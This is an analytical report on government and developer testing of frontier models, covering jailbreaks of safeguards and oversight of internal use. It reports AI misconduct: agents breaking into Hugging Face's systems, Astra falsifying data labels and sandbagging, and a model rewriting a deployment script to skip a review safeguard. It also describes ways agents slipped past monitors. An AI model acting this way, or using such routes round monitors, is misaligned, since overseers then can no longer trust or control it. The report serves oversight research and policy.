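Testers can also misjudge how far below the threshold a model is. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and it cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Without a scale of difficulty, "well below the threshold" is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement. Even a wide margin doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong skill. A model could score very badly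 at predicting protein binding and still give useful advice on some other part of making a weapon.

Wider margins lead developers to put heavy safeguards on models that turn out to be harmless, so researchers and security staff have legitimate work slowed or refused. OpenAI accepted this kind of disruption in August, when it tightened controls on Astra before establishing that the model was Critical. Tightening controls early suits short tests much better than requiring proof of danger first, because testers can often say within a few days that they cannot rule out an ability.

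A team with five days could start with tasks that are clearly easier than the threshold, spread over several targets. If the model fails all of them 59 times in a row with a competent scaffold, the test gives the developer's determination real support. If it solves them, testing in the remaining days is unlikely to confirm that the model is below the threshold. The testers would then do better to try to show that it is above the threshold, since one verified success could settle the question.

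## Testing safeguards whose settings may still change

When testers cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the developer's case for releasing a model depends on its safeguards. Safeguards are harder to assess than abilities because a developer can change many of them in hours without altering the model's weights.

### Layers and configurations

OpenAI adds several safeguards to the refusals it trains into its recent models. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity and passes relevant ones to a slower monitor, a separate reasoning model that blocks the riskiest answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations as it writes and can pause an answer for a second check. Automated systems, and sometimes people, review accounts that are flagged too often and can restrict or ban them. Vetted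 customers can get looser settings.

One layer of safeguards can make up for another's failures. When experts attacked GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, they sometimes got the model to answer, but OpenAI reports that the monitor identified the serious cases. If layers fail independently, the chance that a harmful request gets past all of them is the product of the chances for each. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and its monitoring system caught 80.6% of cases in a different cyber test. If the two layers fail independently, roughly 8% of harmful requests would get past both (0.41 × 0.194), but up to 19% could if one attack defeats both at once. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such joint failures less likely.

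The length of an attack also helps the defender. OpenAI expects serious misuse in cybersecurity to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who had to beat the safeguards again in each exchange, and succeeded 90% of the time, would get through 50 in a row only about once in 200 tries. Universal jailbreaks remove this obstacle, so developers and government testers concentrate on finding them.

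Several parts of this system can change after a test even if the model does not:

| Layer | What the developer can change without retraining the model |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Which accounts get the stricter refusal setting that OpenAI built into Astra |
| Classifiers and monitor | The policy they enforce and how readily they block |
| Account enforcement | How many alarms lead to a review or ban, which varies between products |
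| Trusted access | Who qualifies and which blocks no longer apply to them |

A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, meaning the particular combination of these settings, and a finding that "Astra's safeguards held" would mean little unless it named the setting. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a program showing that a flaw is exploitable) with its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's looser setting for vetted defenders, according to OpenAI.

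Safeguard test results for one model may not hold for another. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, but it has to train the activation classifiers separately for each model. A classifier could therefore work well on GPT-5.6 Sol but less well on GPT-6 Sol.

OpenAI also expects to loosen some settings after launch. It released Astra with safeguards that it thought would hinder legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and it planned to keep adjusting them. Testers who attack a model just before launch may therefore face its safeguards at their strictest.

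### Test, fix and retest

Safeguard testing works best as a cycle. Testers look for a successful attack and give the developer a record of it. The developer reproduces the attack, identifies which layer should have stopped it and changes that layer. The testers then replay the old attack and search for a new one. The replay is quick and shows whether the fix stops that attack, but only a new search can show whether the safeguards have become harder to beat.

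The developer also has to check that the fix has not blocked legitimate work, so SecureBio's safeguard test includes harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

The cycle of testing and fixing stops when testers run out of ideas or when the release date arrives. If the release date comes first, customers get a last round of fixes that no outsider has tried to break. The developer can avoid this by freezing the settings a few days before launch, but if testers then find a serious flaw on the last day, it must either delay the release or ship an untested fix.

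### GPT-5.5: the retest that failed

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before UK AISI completed this cycle. The institute's experts had spent six hours developing their universal jailbreak, which worked on all of OpenAI's malicious queries, even in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. But the version it supplied to UK AISI had a configuration issue, and the institute could not verify whether the final set-up worked. OpenAI has not described the issue, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether a layer was missing or the wrong settings were on.

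OpenAI also ran red-teaming campaigns with other outside experts. It reported that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". This result does not appear to cover UK AISI's jailbreak, because OpenAI describes the institute's test separately. OpenAI did not report whether anyone had replayed that jailbreak against the launch version.

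Even a successful replay would have answered only part of the question. UK AISI had taken six hours to find its first universal jailbreak, and how long the next one would take was at least as important. The institute's published result is a jailbreak of an earlier configuration, so it neither supports nor refutes OpenAI's finding that the safeguards GPT-5.5 launched with "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI did not breach its framework by releasing the model without the institute's confirmation.

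This gap was fairly easy to close. OpenAI's staff could have replayed the recorded attack and published the result. UK AISI could also have attacked the public product after launch, since safeguards need to be tested on the version customers use. UK AISI may have done this, but neither it nor OpenAI has published such a result.

### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was tested in several rounds. OpenAI gave UK AISI grey-box access to the safeguards, so the institute could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which real attackers would have.

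UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some remained effective throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and they did not seem to make the model less capable on public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

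Four private firms also attacked the safeguards, starting on 3 June, five weeks before launch. They had similar access, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the release. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can fix every reported jailbreak while others remain unreported.

OpenAI's own search shows the same limit. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI's fixes, but the 0% result applies only to that attack.

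OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and its stated aim is to make finding them take attackers "considerable time and effort". UK AISI's results cast doubt on whether it met that aim, since a few hours is not considerable effort for a criminal group. But the institute's experts are unusually skilled and could see information that attackers cannot, so the same search would take most attackers longer. Nobody has published how much longer, and OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient depends heavily on that difference.

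### What outsiders reported on Astra

For Astra, released in September 2026, four private firms again attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To meet them, an attack had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much the attack had reduced the model's ability.

This looks like a big improvement on GPT-5.6, and some of it is probably real. On its own, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither the attacks OpenAI already knew about nor systematic variations on them produced any qualifying exploits on ExploitBench.

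But OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The only such access OpenAI mentions for the private firms is feedback on which layer had blocked a request. Differences in access or effort could explain why the firms found nothing. OpenAI has not published how many hours the firms spent testing.

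On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, while it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. When it released the model two days later, it had added protections against the newly found jailbreaks and was still testing them.

No government body appears in OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing. UK AISI ran its simulated attacks and the Zero Energy range with cyber safeguards switched off, so those tests did not show whether the safeguards would stop a malicious customer. For the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the published outside evidence on that question comes from firms working with OpenAI.

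### The longer collaborations of 2025

In 2025 the government bodies had months to work on safeguards instead of days. UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access it provided:

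- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- helpful-only models;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the reasoning of its monitors.

OpenAI also switched off account bans and let the institute disable some safeguard layers so it could attack others separately. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to the testers' findings.

In response to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, OpenAI made engineering changes to its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed gaps in the settings that let harmful content through without moderation. A test of the model or the classifier alone would probably have missed these gaps.

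By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they triggered many alerts. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who did the same.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but with more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

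Anthropic worked with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received systems ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, along with classifier scores and internal documents. They could develop an attack on a less protected system and then adapt it to more protected ones. Anthropic patched several of the flaws they found. One universal jailbreak exposed a whole class of weakness, so Anthropic redesigned the system instead of blocking only that attack. A change that large would be hard to make if testing took place only a few days before release.

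The companies wrote most of this history and chose which flaws to describe. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools, and NIST reports that the two institutes worked in partnership. There is good evidence that long collaborations improve safeguards, but the gains may not carry over from one subject to another. UK AISI spent the summer of 2025 working on OpenAI's biology safeguards, and a year later it was breaking the company's cyber safeguards within hours.

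### What hours to a jailbreak can measure

The time experts need to find a first jailbreak is the simplest measure of a safeguard's strength. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* gave what are probably the underlying figures, 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

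The comparison shows that developers can make safeguards much stronger in a short time. Davies also reported that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Developers therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer, and they need to test its safeguards separately.

The finding covers two models and some types of request, so it does not mean that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. UK AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

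Search times are also noisy. If each hour of searching has the same chance of success, a single search that takes six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 240 hours. Under the same assumption, if UK AISI had searched once per model, the search times for two equally strong safeguards would have differed by a factor of 40 or more about once in 20 comparisons. Skilled work is probably less random than this, so the later model very likely was harder to break, but how many times harder is uncertain.

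The number also depends on who is searching and what they can see. Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning work faster than attackers who cannot, and testers with account bans switched off never have to start again with a new account. Both conditions make the safeguards look weaker than they are in use. But many attackers can search at once. If the average search takes 7 hours and 100 people search independently, the first success will come after about 4 minutes on average. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort.

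Better tools also shorten the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took experts seven hours to break in 2025 might therefore take much less time now, even if it is unchanged. A published time to jailbreak should come with its date, the testers' access and the methods they had available.

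The time taken to find a first jailbreak is weak evidence of how many others remain. Suppose a system has *M* jailbreaks, all equally hard to find. Fixing one multiplies the average time to find the next by *M*/(*M* − 1), so the next search would take twice as long on average if there were two jailbreaks, but only about 1% longer if there were 100. The times from successive rounds would therefore be much more informative than the first one alone. UK AISI found a jailbreak in every round of GPT-5.6 testing, which suggests that many remained, but OpenAI did not publish how long each round took.

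### What a claim of "sufficient" safeguards would need

The number of hours testers spend searching for jailbreaks cannot by itself show that safeguards are sufficient. Testers first need an agreed definition of failure. In its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic worried most about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's initial test was whether an attack worked on "multiple examples". An attack that worked on a third of the questions might count as a safeguard failure under OpenAI's test but not under Anthropic's, so the two companies' search times would not be comparable. A common rating system for jailbreaks would help, and OpenAI says it is working on one with industry partners.

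The developer also needs to show how quickly it notices and repairs a failure. If attackers need *S* days on average to find a new universal jailbreak and the company needs *R* days to detect and block it, a working jailbreak exists for a fraction *R*/(*S* + *R*) of the time. If attackers find one every seven days and repairs take one day, that is about 12%. If repairs take a week, it is 50%. Cutting the repair time can therefore reduce exposure as much as making jailbreaks harder to find. OpenAI has a round-the-clock team to respond to such failures, but it has published no repair times for the jailbreaks UK AISI found in 2026.

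Testers could measure part of this by attacking the public product from ordinary accounts and recording how long each account lasted. The company's leadership would know about the exercise, but its enforcement staff would not. UK AISI could not do this in its 2025 tests because OpenAI had switched the bans off, so it had to infer from the number of alarms that real attackers would be caught.

Product tests cannot check other parts of the claim, such as the vetting of Daybreak Blue customers or the number of capable attackers. OpenAI assesses cyber misuse across a whole operation or campaign, whereas a tester usually sees a handful of conversations. The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on an internal safeguards report, and the public version leaves out details that could help attackers. A government body would have to read the internal report to judge whether the safeguards are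 sufficient.

UK AISI has published principles for evaluating safeguards and an example of a safety case for protections against misuse. A developer could use that format to list the layers of safeguards it relies on, what each has to achieve and what evidence supports it. The case should also list the changes that would require new tests, such as a looser blocking threshold, a new group of trusted customers or a move to another model. Without such a list, the developer could loosen the safeguards one setting at a time and keep citing tests of the stricter version.

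## Models used inside the company

A developer has usually been using a model for weeks by the time it goes on sale, which is when classifiers, account bans and customer vetting start to matter. Staff have the model write code, run experiments and grade other models' answers. The company also runs its own tests of dangerous abilities well before it has a version worth sending to outsiders. Government testers come late because they want a checkpoint close to the one the public will get, and because their agreements with developers are about release.

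A tester who waited for a release candidate would have missed OpenAI's internal use of both GPT-6 Astra and its successor. OpenAI used Astra internally for at least 27 days before releasing it on 3 September 2026. It was already running the model on 7 August, when it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August. It restarted a large paused training run that same day, so this was probably the same run. Four days into the training, OpenAI used 10,000 agents at once, running on the new model, to work on a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. They finished on 5 September.

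### What can go wrong before release

Shortly before OpenAI raised its concern about Astra, agents running other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. An unreleased or stripped-down model inside a company can therefore be less restrained than the product that government testers attack. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended environments.

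Sabotage is a particular worry inside an AI company because the model works on the systems that are supposed to control it. It could switch off monitoring, weaken a safety test or falsify research data. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's rate is about 200 times lower, but a developer may run a model on many thousands of tasks, and one false result in the wrong experiment could mislead the people deciding whether the next model is safe.

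Theft of the weights is also a bigger danger before release than a test of the product suggests. The company holds many checkpoints, some helpful-only. An outsider or an employee could steal the weights, perhaps by making the model help, or the model could try to copy its own weights elsewhere. Testing the model through an account doesn't show who can access the weight files.

The third risk exists even if a model is never released to customers or stolen. If a model speeds up AI research, its developer gets the next model sooner and has less time to work out how to control it. OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. One of the tests behind that finding used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41, and OpenAI says this was below its indicative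 threshold. An outside team could run similar tests, but it could not measure how much the model was speeding up the company's work, since that depends on how many copies the company runs and what it uses them for.

### Frameworks that set conditions for internal use

OpenAI's framework sets conditions on large-scale internal deployment at the High level in cybersecurity and on development at the Critical level. It gives no number for "large-scale", so the company decides when a trial by a few teams has become a large-scale deployment.

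Google DeepMind extended its framework to internal use in September 2025. Under that version, it reviews the safety case before a large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached the company's thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy was narrower. It required stronger security for the weights of any model that crossed certain capability thresholds, whether or not the company sold access to the model.

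In all three cases, the company writes the condition and judges whether it has met it. The same is true of most release conditions, but after a release, customers, journalists and independent researchers can at least try the model. Nobody outside the company can try a model that is only used internally.

### What OpenAI did for Astra

OpenAI describes several safeguards for Astra's internal use. It encrypted the model's checkpoints and tightened control over who could open them. It monitored all internal activity in which Astra used tools, including evaluations and training runs, and the monitor could page staff who were able to stop the work. Before Astra became widely available inside the company as a coding agent, it had to pass new alignment tests and then a period of restricted use.

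These are serious measures, and they slowed the company down. OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less disruptive measures. It is harder to establish how well these ones worked, and the published evidence varies by measure.

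OpenAI has published no test of the encryption. Experiments on the model would reveal little about the encryption, so an inspector would need to know who holds the keys and whether a copy of the weights is ever unencrypted on a machine that many people can access.

There is much more evidence about the monitoring, but it is mixed. OpenAI instructed Astra to escape from a restricted computing environment and switch off a monitoring process while doing ordinary coding work. Astra never evaded a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions. In the simulated sabotage of company systems described earlier, such a monitor missed very little. In one run it missed, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a permitted test, alongside genuine work.

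Quieter misconduct is much harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on software tasks, the first layer of its production monitoring caught fewer than half of the cases. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, the layer caught 2.1%. On questions testing dangerous knowledge, the layer caught almost no cases for either Astra or Sol. Astra was again acting under instruction, but a model that deliberately does poor safety research is one of the main threats in internal use. On this evidence, "universal" describes the monitor's coverage of activity better than its ability to detect misconduct.

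In October 2026 METR reported that two researchers, one of its own and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had spent three weeks with deep access testing the internal monitoring that OpenAI used as of 21 July. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it and, at the start, no monitoring of reinforcement learning runs. The review predates most of Astra's safeguards, but it remains the closest that outsiders are known to have come to testing such a system from within. The finding about reinforcement learning runs seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its earlier monitoring covered "many" frontier training runs, although the two accounts may refer to different dates.

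The alignment tests are the least documented of the safeguards. OpenAI does not say which tests could block internal use or what result a model needed. One plausible candidate is a test prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems and left a second, easier target in the surrounding infrastructure that a well-behaved model should not attack. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. A model could also leave the target alone because it recognised a trap. Astra's written reasoning seemed to be mostly about whether the task was impossible, which counts somewhat against that explanation. However, Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

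OpenAI's description of the gate mentions "Astra models as coding agents". It is unclear whether a model four days into training had to pass the same tests before 10,000 agents used it for mathematics. If it did not, the gate did not cover one of the largest internal uses OpenAI has disclosed.

OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in internal use. It replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex up to the last step, then had Astra take that step while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4, where 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

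Astra received 34 flags at that grade, and Sol received 73. In one case, Astra rewrote the deployment script to exempt unreviewed changes from a safeguard that allowed staff to deploy code only from the main, reviewed branch. The rate is low, about 6 in every 10,000 tasks, but a company running 10,000 tasks a day would have about six such cases daily.

Neither model received a grade 4, the grade for conduct that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of thumb used earlier, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks puts the true rate below about 1 in 18,000. This bound covers only plans that the monitor can recognise and that show up in a single step, whereas a careful saboteur would spread its work over many steps. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models.

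### Whether a government saw any of this

One of UK AISI's pre-release tests of Astra bears directly on internal use. UK AISI placed the model in a simulated AI company and asked it to help with safety research. According to OpenAI, Astra never sabotaged the work unprompted and very rarely refused to help. This is useful evidence about the model's inclinations, though, as with other simulated tests, the model may have recognized that the setting wasn't real.

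OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's work. But UK AISI built its test of attacks on outside software projects in response to incidents such as those in its own July tests, so at least that test must have taken place in the weeks between those tests and the launch. OpenAI had begun running Astra internally by the launch, and possibly well before.

The institute does not seem to have examined the internal safeguards, and it did not finish its tests of whether Astra could get past a monitor. OpenAI's account mentions no government review of the encryption, the internal monitoring or the alignment gate.

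Even less is on record about American testing. The Astra system card describes no test by CAISI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company had gone through its standard testing process with the government and that the government had asked for no changes, so American officials probably did test the model at some point. A standard process built around release would not normally cover a company's internal controls, and officials could have asked for no changes because they approved those controls or because they never looked at them. Some of the work may also be classified.

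CAISI has tested "unreleased" models, but that term could cover both models about to launch and models a company intends to keep for internal use. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* does not specify which kind CAISI tested. NIST's description of the agreements does not rule out testing models in purely internal use, and the provisions on joint research might well allow it. But the description includes no requirement that developers offer such tests, or even tell CAISI that the models exist.

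### GPT-6.1 Astra

A model that is never released to the public may never undergo this kind of testing. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported on 28 September that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

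OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra reflects well on its release standards. The company's own tests led to the decision, and they found what a government tester would have wanted to find. But shelving a release does not remove a model from the company's computers. Staff could go on using GPT-6.1 Astra for research, or train a later model on its output. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions would be riskier to work with than most, and the decision not to release it does not show whether staff stopped using it.

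Under OpenAI's rules for Astra models, a version that failed the alignment gate should not have become widely available to staff. This would protect the company if the internal gate were as strict as the standard for release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is. It may be looser, since OpenAI could reasonably think that trained employees under constant monitoring can handle a model that the public cannot.

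Government testers were unlikely to fill the gap. That same month, Kelly described reports that UK AISI would not get to test OpenAI's next model, which may have been this one. When a launch is cancelled, the developer also has less reason to offer access, and a testing body has less reason to spend scarce staff time on the model. Stricter release standards could make this worse, because models that take longer to qualify for release spend longer in internal use.

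### What developers must report

Three sets of rules deal with internal use in some way, and they differ in who learns what.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and deals most directly with internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

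The summary is an advance because it does not depend on a release, and it would cover GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The Act does not let the office demand the model to check the company's work.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception in a test designed to elicit it. As far as is known, the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not have qualified unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

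Signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit to providing more detail, but generally later. They send the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, a report on each model when they place it on the European market. The report describes how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Under the AI Act, the law behind the Code, the European Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

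These duties apply to models on the market. The preamble to the Act says that a model does not count as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A shelved model used only for research seems to fit that exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that wrote a product's code or generated training data for a model on sale. The answer could determine whether the AI Office learns of models like GPT-6.1 Astra.

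The White House accord of September 2026 applies during training as well as deployment, so in timing it reaches further than the American testing agreements. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
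- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Under the accord, reports go no further than the company's board, and none of the layers of oversight gives a government the model, the auditor's findings or notice that a new model is in use. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and reports Trump's suggestion that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise. Officials from his AI task force have since met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan reports January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. Those standards could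 still require companies to share findings with the government.

The executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to models and encourages developers to share them with certain operators of critical infrastructure, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The voluntary access period covers the 30 days before launch, so it never starts for a model with no launch date. For Astra, it would have started on 4 August, three days before OpenAI said that the model might be Critical.

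| Arrangement | Covers a model that is never released? | What a government gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | A summary of the company's own risk assessment, and incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not, if use is purely internal | A report on the model when it goes on the market |
| EU AI Act | Probably not, if use is purely internal | Access to the model, if the Commission requests it |
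| White House accord | Yes | Nothing specified; reports go to the company's board |
| June 2026 order | No | Access to the model, if the developer volunteers it |
| CAISI agreements | Not stated | Access to the model, on terms agreed with the developer |

Arrangements that clearly cover unreleased models give governments at most a document. Governments get access to the model itself only through arrangements that depend on its release or on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

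Governments could narrow the gap by tying access to a stage of internal use as well as to the launch. OpenAI's alignment gate would be a convenient stage, because the company already holds models there until they pass. Government testers could run a few of their own alignment tests and plant simulated sabotage to see whether the monitor alerts anyone. This would take days, and they could do it on the company's premises, so the model's weights would not have to leave.

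Developers would have two fair objections. Internal versions change often, and a government that tested each one would soon run out of staff. Early access also lets more people know what a company is building, and some companies will not want even their own government to know, let alone a foreign one. Testing only the first version of each new generation that passes the gate would address the first objection. The second is harder to address, because testers can't check whether the monitoring works without seeing much of what it monitors.

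## Stating what was shown and which adherence questions stay unanswered

Testers cannot answer several questions about adherence from the model alone, including whether the company's staff used it under the right conditions. The table sorts the main questions by what it would take to answer them.

| What it takes | Question | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Today's access | Can this version do a particular dangerous task? | None if it succeeds |
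| Today's access | Can experts beat the safeguards as set up for the test? | None if they succeed, apart from a record of the settings |
| Today's access | Does the model misbehave in a given simulation? | Signs that it would act the same way outside one |
| More time or deeper access | Is its success rate on a set of tasks very low? | Enough runs, with a large enough token budget |
| More time or deeper access | Does it have an ability that prompts do not bring out? | Fine-tuning on worked examples |
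| More time or deeper access | Do repaired safeguards hold? | A replay of old attacks and a search for new ones, on the launch settings |
| More time or deeper access | Can it get past a monitor in practice? | Long tests with tools |
| Beyond outside testing | Does the released system match the tested one? | Weight identifiers and a record of settings |
| Beyond outside testing | Did the developer run its own tests when its framework says? | Dated logs and a list of planned tests |
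| Beyond outside testing | Did internal use meet its conditions? | Usage logs and an inspection of the controls |
| Beyond outside testing | Do later updates change nothing? | Records of each change, and new tests |
| Beyond outside testing | Would every elicitation method leave the model below the threshold? | More than any finite test can supply |

When a model fails a test, testers have to ask whether it would succeed with more runs, a larger budget or fine-tuning, but how they ration their time can stop them from finding out. In 2024, the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests that involve manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming takes several weeks. Testers move to a slower tier only if the faster one produces a concerning or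 surprising result. This saves staff time, but if the automated tests missed a model's ability, the model would never reach the tests most likely to find it.

### What company records could settle

Four of the five questions that lie beyond outside testing concern facts that somebody inside the company knows or could look up.

Testers can check whether the released system matches the tested one by sending both the same prompts. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the systems differ. Matching answers show much less, because two versions can agree on every prompt the testers try and differ on others. For instance, a tester without the password could have mistaken Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models for weaker ones.

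An inspector could do better by working on the company's own machines and comparing hashes of the weights behind the testers' account and the public service. If the hashes differed, the inspector would need to know why, because companies often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the hash. Comparing hashes would not have revealed the configuration issue that kept UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so the inspector would have to compare settings too.

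Experiments on a model cannot show when, or whether, its developer tested it. OpenAI did not run separate tests for the Critical biology threshold on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High threshold. The reason is sensible, and OpenAI disclosed it. If it had not, no experiment on Luna would have shown that the tests were missing.

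Dated logs would show when a company ran its tests, provided nobody had altered them. The company could send its auditor a hash of each results file on the day of the test, so the auditor could later confirm that the file had not changed. But it could still run a test ten times and send only the most convenient result. To prevent this, it would have to give the auditor its list of planned tests in advance.

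Logs can partly establish whether internal use met its conditions, because they can show who ran the model, on what date, and whether the monitor was on. It is harder to establish whether the monitor was good enough, because planting simulated sabotage would test it only against tricks the inspector had thought of.

The claim that later updates change nothing covers both what the developer changed and what effect the changes had. Records can settle the first, and new tests can measure the second. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card about dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model. Such an agent has more time and more opportunities than a model in a chat window, even if the weights are the same. UK AISI's 2024 list of reasons to test a system again includes changes of this kind, such as new tools and longer context windows (the amount of text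 a model can take in at once).

The same list includes advances by outsiders, such as a new agent framework or a new way to get round safeguards, so a test result can go out of date even if the company changes nothing. Comparisons over time also become harder when developers replace their tests. OpenAI has retired VulnLMP, which it relied on to place GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, so comparing a later model with those two will require different evidence.

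Even complete records would not answer every question about adherence, because some of the rules are vague. An auditor could find that 400 employees had used a model in a given week and still not know whether that counted as the "large-scale" deployment for which OpenAI requires safeguards. Developers can fix this by defining their terms in advance.

### The question that no finite test can settle

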